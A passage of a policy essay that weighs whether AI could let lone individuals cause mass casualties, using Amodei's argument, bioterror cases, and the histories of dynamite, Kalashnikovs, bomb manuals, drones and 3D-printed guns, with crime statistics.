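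By the time the bet fell due, COVID-19 had caused far more than a million casualties. Most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed that nobody could dismiss a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they put off settling. In June 2021 they wrote that the bet might never be settled. In an undated article, the science writer Matt Ridley expected them to settle at the end of the year and Rees to pay, though he thought that would probably be the wrong result.

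We would learn little about malicious people from either outcome of the bet. If investigators proved a leak, Rees would win because of an accident among trained scientists, which is no evidence of how many people want mass death. If Pinker won, that would be only weak evidence against a serious risk. Under the power law above, assuming one attack a year, the chance of an attack with a million casualties is about 0.1% a year, or 0.4% over the four years from 2017 to 2020. Even someone who put the chance over those years at 20% would have expected no such attack. The bet also closed almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

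The reason for the delay in settling the $400 bet may be more informative than the result. Two careful men who wanted to settle it could not agree that the cause of the disease was known, even after millions of deaths and a worldwide search for its origin. A malicious release might be just as hard to identify, in which case even the largest biological attacks could be missing from the record.

### Amodei's argument

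Pinker multiplies two small fractions, the share of people who want destruction and the share who have the skill to cause it. Amodei argues that AI could push the second fraction close to one.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), starts from Joy's essay, which he first read 25 years earlier. He argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, so the danger from individuals is limited as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably cannot release a plague. Amodei adds that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and would need extraordinary malice, grievance or instability to throw that away. He accepts that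 there are exceptions, such as Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

Amodei fears an AI system that guides an average person through a long process over weeks or months, rather than one that just recites a dangerous fact. The system would help when something goes wrong, much as technical support helps a customer who knows nothing about computers. If AI can do that, the loner no longer needs a virologist's years of training. Amodei suspects that many people have the motive, and concludes that "sooner or later one of them will do it".

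He himself raises what he considers the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone else make. A model may be useful for an attack in principle, but the people who want to kill may never use it that way. A biological attack might infect the attacker. It fits poorly with the military fantasies many violent people have, and it is hard to aim at particular victims. It may also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not sustain even with help.

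In a footnote he adds that mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, without any change in technology that would explain the shift. This is evidence against the idea that killers choose the deadliest weapon they can get. But one notorious biological attack might start a new fashion.

Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can shift for no visible reason, and ideological terrorists can be patient, as the 11 September hijackers showed.

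The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sums up the objection as "People Don't Do Things". People who seriously try to cause mass harm are rare and mostly bad at it; otherwise the world would already look very different, even without AI. He thinks this is also why safeguards on AI models work in practice. A determined person can get around any of them, but making misuse annoying enough deters most people who would attempt it. But damage from such attacks follows a power law, so the first competent attempt could be catastrophic. By then it would be too late to withdraw the model used, especially if its weights were public.

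The weakest part of Amodei's argument is the phrase "sooner or later". He is right that a rare motive only has to appear once, but if it appears once in a thousand years, societies would have a long time to build defences. Neither he nor Bostrom estimates how rare it is, and the attack record doesn't provide an estimate either.

### Do skilled people lack the motive?

The claim that few people have both the ability and the motive to kill on a large scale is easier to check than the number who have the motive, and the evidence on it is mixed. For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog studied the education of violent Islamist extremists. Of those whose university subject they could establish, around 45% had studied engineering, far above engineers' share of the population. They also found engineers over-represented on the violent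 far right, but not on the far left. Torres cites a similar pattern in the Earth Liberation Front, whose members were mostly well-educated, technologically literate men. Kaufman goes further and expects the wish for human extinction to be disproportionately common among engineering-minded people who trust moral arithmetic, some of whom could work carefully in secret for years.

In response to the general finding that many terrorists are educated, Amodei argues that if an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, however skill and motive are related in the population. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 1 million are skilled. One in 100,000 unskilled people wants to carry out an attack, compared with one in a million skilled people, so 990 unskilled people and one skilled person have the motive. If only skilled people can succeed, the one successful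 attacker will be highly educated, even though skilled people are ten times less likely to want an attack. If a tool then gave everyone the skill, the number of capable attackers would rise from one to 991.

This works for successful attackers, but less well for the extremists Gambetta and Hertog studied, because a person can join a violent movement without being able to build anything, and they found little sign that the movements had recruited engineers for their technical skills. Their results count against the idea that technical training generally keeps people away from violence. The results are weaker evidence about biologists, and the engineers in the data mostly joined movements with political aims and used ordinary weapons.

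The most relevant case in biology is the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. The letters killed five people and injured 17, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime anthrax researcher for the US Army, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Amodei writes only that Ivins "seems to have" been responsible.

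If the FBI was right, a trained scientist with a career to lose did turn to murder. But some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which would be strange if the sender wanted to kill as many people as possible. He may have been able to kill more people than he wanted to, unlike Amodei's loner, who wants to kill more people than he can.

Other cases among life scientists are hard to find. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic institutes. One participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and most thought the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They named the anthrax letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far. These are scientists' opinions of their own colleagues, who would hide any bad intentions. Still, one disputed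 case is a small number given that thousands of people have had the relevant training for decades.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model amateurs, disgruntled scientists and governments as actors who must each pass a chain of independent steps to release a biological agent. Weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, but more powerful actors are more likely to pass each step. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 amateurs, 1,000 trained scientists and 10 states all try, with chances of 10%, 50% and 90% of passing each step. The table gives the expected number of successes.

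| Steps in the chain | Amateurs | Scientists | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 8.1 |

When a disaster requires a long chain of steps, a powerful actor is the most likely source, even though amateurs vastly outnumber the rest. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. Montague (2023) describes the paper as arguing that graduate students and citizen biohackers, as a class, make up most of the danger, but in the model this is true only when the chain is short.

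The model fits part of Amodei's argument well, since a tool that removes steps shifts the danger towards people with little skill. But a single hard step could block that shift. Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit what an actor can achieve. If AI made nine of ten steps certain for the 100,000 amateurs but left them one chance in a million at the tenth, the expected number of successes among all of them would be only 0.1. So an AI system that explains virology perfectly might add little to the danger if the hardest step is getting materials or doing the hands-on work, but a great deal if it is knowing what to do.

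## Dynamite, assault rifles, bomb manuals and drones

Dynamite, the Kalashnikov rifle, bomb-making manuals and cheap drones all made killing easier, and each reached huge numbers of people, including some who wanted to kill. Their histories give some idea of how much harm follows when a dangerous tool becomes widely available, and of what limits it.

### Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment

In *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin studies dynamite and the Kalashnikov to try to predict which new technologies violent groups will adopt. She calls the process "lethal empowerment".

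In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin argues that much depends on who controls a technology while it is new. She describes most of the twentieth century as a closed technological revolution, in which scientific and military elites could keep nuclear weapons and radar to themselves because these were expensive, hard to develop and officially secret. In an open revolution, anyone can buy the technology, and hobbyists find uses for it that the inventor never considered. Cronin thinks the present open revolution began around 1993, when the American government started sharing technologies it had funded, such as the internet. The previous open revolution came at the end of the nineteenth century, so she looks to dynamite rather than the atomic bomb for clues about digital tools.

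*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) lists the features that Cronin says violent groups look for in a weapon. It should be easy to get, cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide and effective. It also helps if the weapon suits many situations, works well with other new tools, can be used in unexpected ways and has symbolic power, like the Kalashnikov, which appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. Such weapons are rarely the most advanced available, and insurgents have mostly adapted things that were already in wide use.

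Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) debated the book with Cronin in *Roundtable XII-14*. The political scientist Deborah Avant pointed out that nearly all the features on the list also make a technology good for peaceful purposes. This seriously limits the list's use in deciding what to restrict, since a mobile phone has most of the features. Avant also thought Cronin trusted governments too much, because technology helps them do harm as well, and clumsy regulation could hold back useful work. Cronin replied that she had set out to explain violence by non-state groups, and that the book does describe abuses by states, such as the Soviet army's killing of Hungarian insurgents in 1956. She wants a middle way between repression and leaving the market alone.

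Avant also asked why Cronin had chosen these two weapons. Cronin answered that they had an outsized effect on political violence, and that she had also examined explosives that failed to catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. This is a reasonable way to study how weapons spread, but a study built around the two most notorious cases can't show how often an open technology turns into a serious weapon. Someone deciding whether to release a new technology would want to know that. The physicist Ruth Howes, who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society, thought Cronin had not made a strong case that terrorists could carry out the new kinds of attack she feared.

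### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel designed dynamite to be more powerful than gunpowder and safer to handle than nitroglycerine, and he sold it to mines and railway builders. It also let one person carry a deadly bomb by hand. Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents and his own factories, but competitors introduced as many as 125 varieties, and governments were reluctant to restrict something that industry wanted so badly. Armies had little interest in it because it was too unstable for long-range artillery. The criminologist Boyd Brown notes in his review for Law and colleagues that this let terrorists get ahead of the military in making small bombs.

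The Russian group Narodnaya Volya killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881, and Irish republicans and anarchists in many countries also took up dynamite. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings, and Hammes reports that the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that the supply of explosives mattered, though factories also tended to be near mines, railways and cities, where bombers would have found more targets.

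In the United States, anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. Other people must have set off bombs too, because by 1908 the *New York Times* was reporting one a month in Chicago alone. In one of the worst attacks, a bomb on Wall Street in 1920 killed at least 30 people and wounded more than 300.

Hammes also describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings. If he is right, dynamite increased both the chance that an attempt succeeded and the number of attempts. Bostrom likewise expects a first successful attack to lead to more attempts.

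According to Hammes, regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate, until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. Europe and America differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for any particular law. It does suggest that societies could reduce the violence through regulation or by addressing grievances, and that they had decades to try.

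### The Kalashnikov rifle

The Kalashnikov fits Cronin's open model less well. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948, and Stalin kept it secret because he believed it gave his soldiers an advantage. According to Brown's review in Law and colleagues, the Soviet Union did not supply it even to North Korea during the Korean War. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of an insurgent holding one. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used the rifle to win allies and as a kind of currency. Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it, and Yugoslavia had copied it without Soviet help.

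The Kalashnikov was light, reliable and simple enough for people with little training to shoot accurately. It let small groups of insurgents match government troops at close range, which was a large advantage because the insurgents usually chose when to attack. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin thinks the Kalashnikov was an important reason for the increase, but not the only one. European empires were also collapsing after 1950, and the superpowers were giving rebels many other weapons.

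Cronin says Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year. That may be too high, since it is close to common estimates of all gun murders each year. Even a much lower figure would make the Kalashnikov far deadlier than dynamite bombings ever were. But a great many people cause these deaths, each killing only a few. A gunman can shoot only people within range, and others can shoot back.

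A determined government kept the rifle from outsiders for about eight years, so restriction can work while the owner wants it to. The government then stopped restricting the rifle for political reasons, and some of the regimes that made it later faced rebels who carried it. This history supports Howard's distrust of the governments and companies that would hold a restricted technology, but not his belief that wide access is safer, because the deaths came after the rifle had spread.

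### Bomb manuals and the number of bombings

A bomb manual is a closer parallel to a chatbot's answers than a stick of dynamite is, because it provides only knowledge. The best-known American manual, *The Anarchist Cookbook*, had sold two million copies by 1993, according to Powerbase. After a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995, Congress asked the Justice Department to find out how easily people could get bomb-making instructions.

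Bomb-making instructions were very easy to find. U.S. Department of Justice (1997) investigators found at least 50 relevant publications in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts through a single website. Ordinary magazines could also provide enough information. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted that he had worked from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a murderer.

It was harder to show how much the instructions had helped. Police had found manuals belonging to people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, for instance, but often could not prove that a bomber had followed one. Three people in Oklahoma did follow a manual in 1995, and the FBI arrested them before they could attack. One person wrote to an online group that he had tried a recipe posted there and nearly blown his arms off.

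Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered bomb-making texts from the internet in at least 30 bombing cases. The United States had more than 14,000 bombings from 1985 to 1995, although many went unsolved and few people were online for most of that time. The Justice Department expected published instructions to keep playing a significant role in terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, Congress then made it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that it be used in a violent federal crime, or to teach someone known to be planning one.

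If ignorance had been the main thing stopping would-be bombers, bombings should have increased as the internet brought manuals into almost every home. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has collected records since 1975. The table's counts up to 1995 come from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Explosives incidents*, those for 2004 and 2006 from the United States Bomb Data Center's *Explosives Incidents 2004*, and the last two from ATF's *2019 Explosives Incident Report*. The counts exclude firebombs.

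| Year | Bombings reported in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 870 |
| 1983 | 575 |
| 1990 | 1,275 |
| 1994 | 1,916 |
| 1995 | 1,562 |
| 2004 | 655 |
| 2006 | 476 |
| 2018 | 289 |
| 2019 | 251 |

Bombings more than tripled between 1983 and 1994, when hardly anyone was online, then fell by 87% while nearly everyone gained access to the internet. Roughly one American adult in seven used the internet in 1995, half did by 2000, and nine in ten did by 2019.

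Counts after 2019 are harder to compare. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Bombings Your State Had Last Year* (2022) gives 381 for 2021, ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report* gives 353 for 2024, and ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* gives 254 for 2025. In 2021 ATF began adding incidents from news reports and other open sources, which raises the count. But state and local agencies report voluntarily, and the count is lowered by a drop in the number participating, from 2,529 in 2019 to 2,004 in ATF's *2022 Explosives Incident Report*. Changes in reporting could also explain some of the earlier 87% fall, but probably not all of it.

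These figures support the benign view. They fit Hotz's claim that anyone serious enough to build a bomb would find the information anyway, and the idea that very few people want to build one. They do not prove that the manuals were harmless, because other changes could have hidden the manuals' effect. Violent crime of most kinds fell after the early 1990s. After Oklahoma City and the attacks of 11 September 2001, police worked much harder to catch bombers early, the federal government tightened the rules for buying explosives, and sellers of precursor chemicals (ordinary products that can be used in bombs, such as some fertilisers) began watching for suspicious customers. Suppose these changes alone would have cut bombings from 1,916 a year to 125, and online manuals then doubled the number. The count would be 250, almost exactly the 2019 figure, and half of those bombings would be due to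 the manuals.

A count also treats a firework in a letterbox the same as a truck bomb. Bombings fell by 18% in 1995, the year of the Oklahoma City attack. In 2025 only 92 of the 254 bombings involved improvised devices, and more than half involved other explosives, a category that includes fireworks, which people can misuse without a manual. The internet could have greatly helped the rare bomber who wants a massacre without visibly changing the total.

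The United States Bomb Data Center figures also suggest that the difficulty of making and handling bombs safely held bombers back. From 2004 to 2006, when instructions were already easy to find online, 1,596 bombings killed 11 people. In the same three years, 107 homemade bombs went off before anyone had put them in place, and these killed 17 people, presumably including many of those making or carrying them.

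Some people have built working bombs from published instructions. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, used instructions from al-Qaeda's online magazine *Inspire*, as Hammes recounts.

### Cheap drones

A commercial drone lets an attacker strike from a distance, which used to require artillery or an air force. As early as 2011, American prosecutors charged Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate from Massachusetts, with plotting to attack the Pentagon with remote-controlled aircraft. Organised groups have done far more with drones. In 2017 Islamic State flew 70 drone missions against Iraqi forces in 24 hours and, according to Hammes, almost stopped them from moving. The soldiers could only shoot back with small arms, which did little good.

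Lawfare reports that African groups followed in about 2020, when Islamic State affiliates and al-Shabaab used drones to scout, film propaganda and support attacks, and that groups later began using them as weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts armed non-state groups with drones in at least nine African countries. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key part when Islamic State's West African branch attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in October 2025. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali have filmed their drones diving onto Russian military vehicles.

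Criminals use drones too. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes a drone dropping a bomb on security forces during a raid by about 2,500 police and soldiers. The best casualty figures come from Colombia, where drone attacks by armed groups rose by 146% in the first five months of 2026 from the same months of 2025. *Drone attacks by Colombian armed groups more than double in early 2026* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) gives the ombudsman's count of 21 people killed and 145 wounded, nearly a third of them civilians. The death count understates the harm, because the buzz of drones has also driven people from their homes and kept them away from fields and clinics.

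These attacks largely answer Howes's doubt about whether violent groups could use the new technology. But most of the users are organisations that already had fighters, money and territory. ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons* finds that the kind of drone a group gets seems to depend on its outside support, the land it controls and its members' technical knowledge. A lone attacker can buy the same quadcopter in a shop but usually has none of these advantages.

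Governments also have drones, so recent wars offer a rough test of LeCun's hope that good people's technology will hold off bad people's. In Mali, air and drone strikes more than doubled after insurgents went on the offensive in April 2026, and recorded deaths from the strikes rose by nearly 150%. Lewis (2026), in *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, links the rise to Russian troops fighting for Mali's military government. This is close to Avant's objection that technology empowers states too. An army's attack drones do little to protect a village from rebel drones. That takes separate equipment, and Colombia has announced a $1.68 billion project to build an anti-drone shield.

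Manufacturers can track drones, a limit that has no equivalent in the older cases. Nobel had no way of knowing who was using his dynamite, but the political scientist Jennifer Spindel notes in Law and colleagues that drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer at every launch. A company that hosts an AI model can monitor its users in a similar way, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor people who run it on their own computers.

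### Limited reach

In all four cases, most people with access never attacked anyone, but their good intentions did not stop the minority who did. That minority killed people for decades but did not destroy the societies it attacked. Regulation, policing and the difficulty of preparing attacks all helped to contain the harm. The weapons' short reach also helped, because a bomb, a rifle or a small drone harms only the people near its target. An attacker who wanted many more victims generally needed more weapons, more helpers or more attacks.

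None of these tools lets one person kill millions. It would take nearly 6,000 bombs as deadly as the one in Oklahoma City to kill a million people. Kalashnikovs may well have killed millions, but only because vast numbers of people fired them over many years. The four histories are good evidence that a society can survive when almost anyone can get a dangerous tool, provided each use can harm only a limited number of people. We can learn very little from them about an engineered pandemic, which would not have that limit.

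## 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas group Defense Distributed, published the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator online. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make nearly all of it at home. Wilson wanted governments to lose control of guns, and he predicted that "the technology will break gun control". Everytown for Gun Safety, an American gun-control organisation that wants printer makers to block the printing of guns, quotes him as a warning in *Printing Violence* (2025).

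One step in the critics' argument is that a digital file and a cheap machine can replace scarce skill and get around controls on factories and shops. The history of printed guns is a good test of that step.

### What a printer replaces

When a gun fires, the barrel and the parts around it must withstand a small explosion. Most of the other parts only hold things in place or move them, and printed plastic can do that fairly well. Printed guns differ mainly in where the maker gets the parts under the most stress.

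A fully printed gun, such as the Liberator, is plastic apart from a few minor pieces. The Liberator fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. Several police forces tested it and concluded, according to *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, that it worked but was dangerous to the user as well as the target.

A hybrid gun is mostly plastic, with metal parts where it needs strength. The metal parts are ordinary hardware, so gun laws do not cover them. Hybrids are more reliable and durable than fully printed guns.

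Many American makers print only the frame or receiver, the body that holds the working parts, and buy the rest from parts sellers. Federal law requires a serial number only on the frame or receiver, and people can buy the other parts without a background check. The finished gun can perform as well as a commercial one because most of its parts are factory-made.

Printers can also make conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun, which fires once for each pull of the trigger, into a machine gun. These devices are illegal under American federal law. They let someone who already has a gun fire many more shots, but they do not arm anyone who has no gun.

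A printed gun still needs ammunition, which a printer cannot make. In Britain a person generally needs a firearm certificate to buy ammunition for a pistol or rifle, while American federal law requires no background check to buy it. A printer therefore removes less of the barrier to having a usable gun in Britain than it might seem to.

### From the Liberator to working guns

*Printing Insecurity?* (Walther 2014), published a year after the Liberator appeared, concluded that existing arms controls were adequate for printed guns, though the technology needed monitoring. That was reasonable when applied to the Liberator, a pistol that might injure its owner. But by about 2020 designers had produced hybrids and printed frames for guns that fired repeatedly without falling apart, and the conclusion no longer held.

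Printers had become cheaper and far more common. In *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, Lieb (2026) cites a trade association's estimate that the number of 3D printers in the world grew from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. Everytown says a reliable beginner's model costs $250. Hardly any of this growth can have come from people who wanted guns. Customers who wanted toys, spare parts and prosthetic hands paid for better printers, and gunmakers benefited, as one would expect with a general-purpose technology.

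Hobbyists also improved the designs by testing one another's guns and correcting the files. They wrote fuller instructions and helped beginners who got stuck. A printer does much of the handwork that a bomb manual leaves to the reader, and an online group can supply some of the experience that a written guide leaves out. By 2023 researchers had found more than 1,000 different gun designs in about 2,100 places online. One site claims over 15,000 downloads of a single hybrid pistol, but not every download leads to a gun, and many of those people may have been curious or just collecting files.

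Printing a gun still takes some skill, but it is hard to say how much. In 2024 police in Detroit found a 14-year-old making printed guns at home as a business. Other people had the files and a printer but did not finish a gun. National Crime Agency (2026) describes a British man whom police arrested in 2021 with an incomplete printed gun. The agency's own experts printed the missing parts from his files and fired the gun, and in August 2026 a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. In a New Zealand case reported by RNZ (2026), a man received three years for attempted manufacture because police had found no complete gun. Arrests do not give a success rate because they do not show how many beginners print a few pieces and give up.

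The designers' motives also matter. Everytown describes the German creator of a very popular hybrid, who spoke against racism in public but anonymously posted hatred of women, Jews and Muslims. He complained that recent extremist movements in Germany had no "body count". When another user asked what he had contributed, he answered "big league", which Everytown takes to mean his gun. Everytown has picked out some of the worst people in the movement, and many others probably just like guns or engineering. But a design needs finishing only once, so one hostile designer can equip the few dangerous people who download it, even if nearly everyone else who does is harmless.

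### Seizures, shootings and deaths

*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) covers 186 cases from around the world between 2014 and August 2023, drawn mainly from news and police reports. In 164 cases, police had seized printed guns, parts or equipment, with no report that anyone had fired them. Only eight cases involved someone firing a gun, including accidents and shots that hurt no one. Six of the eight were in the United States, one was in Canada and one was in Iceland. In two of the eight, the printed part was a conversion device on an ordinary gun. The other 14 cases were offers for sale, police buybacks, uses in war and a few unusual cases, such as that of a Swiss journalist who had a Liberator made for a story.

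The study does not give a number of deaths. Its count of eight shootings is a minimum, because police do not publish every case and reporters may not learn that a gun was printed. The study mentions secrecy as a possible reason for the low count, but also the simpler explanation that people have rarely used these guns.

Police found printed frames with factory parts in 87 cases, hybrids in 64, and fully printed guns, like the plastic pistol that caused alarm in 2013, in only 14. Some cases involved more than one type. A single hybrid design accounted for 46 of the 64 hybrid cases, which suggests that makers prefer using a proven design to creating their own.

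The yearly number of cases stayed in single figures until 2020 and then rose steeply. Better guns and a larger online community probably explain part of the rise. But police also began announcing cases more often and newspapers took more interest, so the true increase may have been smaller.

The American figures on crime come mostly from Everytown. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* reports that 20 cities with five years of data recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Everytown also has records of nearly 350,000 crime guns, but these come from more than 50 cities and cover all five years, so dividing 325 by 350,000 would not give the share of crime guns that were printed. WYSU says only that printed guns are a small number of the guns recovered overall, and that four large manufacturers made more than half of all the guns recovered.

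New Zealand police seized 6,760 guns in 2025, as of December, and 87 of them (about 1.3%) were 3D-printed. Police Scotland (2025) recorded two printed guns between 2020 and mid-2025, even though the search included toys and imitations. One of the two was a lethal weapon.

| Place | Earlier count of printed guns | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 American cities | 32 (2020) | 325 (2024) |
| New York City | 33 (2023) | 123 (2024) |
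| New Zealand | 2 (2022) | 87 (2025, to December) |
| Scotland | 2 (2023) | 0 (2024 to mid-2025) |

The American rows cover guns from crime scenes, while the others cover guns that police recovered or seized for any reason, so the rows are not comparable. None of them includes the number of people shot.

Figures for other countries are less complete. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 15 cases in Australia and ten each in Britain and the Netherlands. The British cases were mostly seizures, while several of the Dutch ones were offers to sell guns. In 2021, Dutch police found a workshop with nine printers. *Law Enforcement in Australia, Spain, U.S. and Canada* reports that the Dutch police had seen signs of an increase, but also that printed guns had not played a large part in criminal violence. In Australia, officers took 21 printed guns from one home in Perth in 2024, compared with the 15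 cases the study had found nationwide over nine years. SBS's *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot* reports that police across Australia are finding more homemade guns, including largely printed ones.

Some of the growing number of printed guns may have replaced other guns rather than added to the total on the streets. American police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Nobody has separated the printed ones from those assembled from kits, which online shops sold without serial numbers or background checks. A federal rule of 2022 treated many kits as guns, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025. Everytown believes people who wanted to avoid the law then turned to printers. If so, some of the printed guns behind the tenfold rise in the 20 cities replaced other untraceable guns, and the marginal risk from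 printing grew by less than the count did.

### Halle, Manhattan and Myanmar

On 9 October 2019, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, a far-right gunman tried to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The door held, and he killed two people nearby. News outlets first reported that he had used guns made partly with a 3D printer. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that none of the guns he used in the attack were made that way, and that the outlets later changed their articles.

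The Halle gunman's homemade weapons jammed several times, which probably saved lives. They show that a person could build a gun at home by older methods, but that it could be unreliable. The failures are not evidence about printed guns, although people who remember Halle as a printed-gun attack may conclude from them that printed guns are unreliable.

The clearest case of a killing with a printed gun came five years later. On 4 December 2024 Luigi Mangione shot Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, from behind on a Manhattan street. According to Everytown, the gun had a printed frame and silencer. Mangione had never been a UnitedHealthcare customer. He had suffered years of back pain and wanted to make a point about health insurance, according to Associated Press' *Luigi Mangione says he's 'not a hero,' apologizes for killing UnitedHealthcare CEO* (2026).

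Mangione pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges in August 2026. NPR's *'I am certainly not a hero'* (2026) reports that a judge will sentence him on 18 December. Prosecutors want life in prison, and his lawyers have asked for 25 years. The judge had dismissed the federal charges that could have brought the death penalty. The Manhattan district attorney is still pursuing a state murder case, which the defence says would try him twice for the same crime. A ruling on whether that case can go ahead is due in the week after 5 December.

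The killing proves that a printed gun can work well enough for a planned murder. It is weaker evidence that printing enables people to kill when they otherwise could not. A lawyer told NPR that this was Mangione's first offence, so he could probably have bought a pistol legally in many states. Printing would have let him avoid a record of the purchase and the federal approval that a silencer requires, but police still arrested him five days later. He also has a master's degree in computer science, so his success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

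After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, many of its opponents took up arms, but factory-made rifles were scarce. Schaufelbühl and colleagues cite a report that anti-government forces used printed guns of the popular hybrid design, and a video that allegedly shows one in combat. There is little evidence of how many they had or whether the guns changed any battle. People have also printed weapon parts in Syria and fins for drone-dropped grenades in Ukraine.

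Wilson's supporters can fairly point to Myanmar, where a freely available file may have helped people resist a dictatorship that controlled the legal supply of guns. But the same file would work equally well for a gang in Perth. Rebels in Myanmar also used captured or purchased factory-made rifles, so even there printed guns were partly a stopgap.

### Why the barrier matters more where guns are scarce

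A printer gives little to someone who can already buy a gun, so printers can matter more where guns are hard to get. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 out of 100 would-be shooters in one country could get a working gun without a printer, and that printers arm two of the other five. The number of armed shooters rises from 95 to 97. In a stricter country, perhaps ten in 100 could get a gun without a printer, and printers arm 20 of the other 90, which triples the number from ten to 30. The stricter country would still have less than a third as many armed shooters as the other, so the increase would not show that its laws had failed.

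The known cases partly fit this pattern. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found about 0.02 cases per 100,000 people in the United States, 0.04 in New Zealand, 0.06 in Australia and 0.10 in Canada, about five times the American rate. But police in some countries announce far more of their cases than police in others, and the researchers searched mainly in four languages. Most European countries had rates below 0.01 despite strict laws, so a shortage of legal guns does not by itself lead people to print them.

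The same pattern may hold within the United States. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun-control group, told NPR that the number of printed guns was growing fastest in the places with the strongest gun laws, and that they mattered less where other guns were easy to get. Gun-control advocates' best example is New York City, where the number recovered nearly quadrupled in a year, but one city over two years is weak evidence.

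Laws also affect which kind of gun people print, because people seem to print whatever the local law makes hard to buy. Printed frames are most common in the United States, where the frame is the only part with a serial number. Germany and Switzerland also control barrels and other important parts, so buying the rest of a gun there is much harder. In Europe and Oceania, hybrids make up most of the printed guns in the study.

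Prices suggest that a scarcity of conventional guns creates a market for printed ones. In the European sale offers that the study found, a hybrid cost between 900 and 2,500 euros. A factory-made submachine gun on the dark web costs more on average, but the hybrid's price is still high for a gun made largely of plastic, and few customers would pay it if they could buy an ordinary pistol in a shop.

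Even where guns are scarce, people have older ways to get one than printing it. In Europe, criminals get many of their guns by converting alarm pistols, which are meant to fire only blanks. In Japan, which has some of the world's strictest gun laws, the man who killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 had built his gun at home from metal pipes. Printing probably lets more people make a usable gun, but some could already make one without it.

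### Laws on files and printers

American states first tried to control the people who make guns. Lieb reports that, by Everytown's count, eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require them to have serial numbers. Everytown admits that such laws are very hard to enforce because people make the guns in private, and argues that someone willing to break the law faces few obstacles.

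Some governments restrict the files used to print guns. Delaware and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them within the state, and California lets people sue those who do. New South Wales in Australia punishes even possessing them. In the United States, uploading a gun file where foreigners can access it generally counts as an illegal export, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The files are still easy to find. American courts are still deciding how far governments may regulate them, as *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports, because a design file is information as well as a step towards a weapon.

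People can exploit gun buybacks for profit when guns are so cheap to print. One man said he received $21,000 in gift cards at an American buyback for printed guns and parts whose materials had cost him about $50. The organisers changed the rules afterwards.

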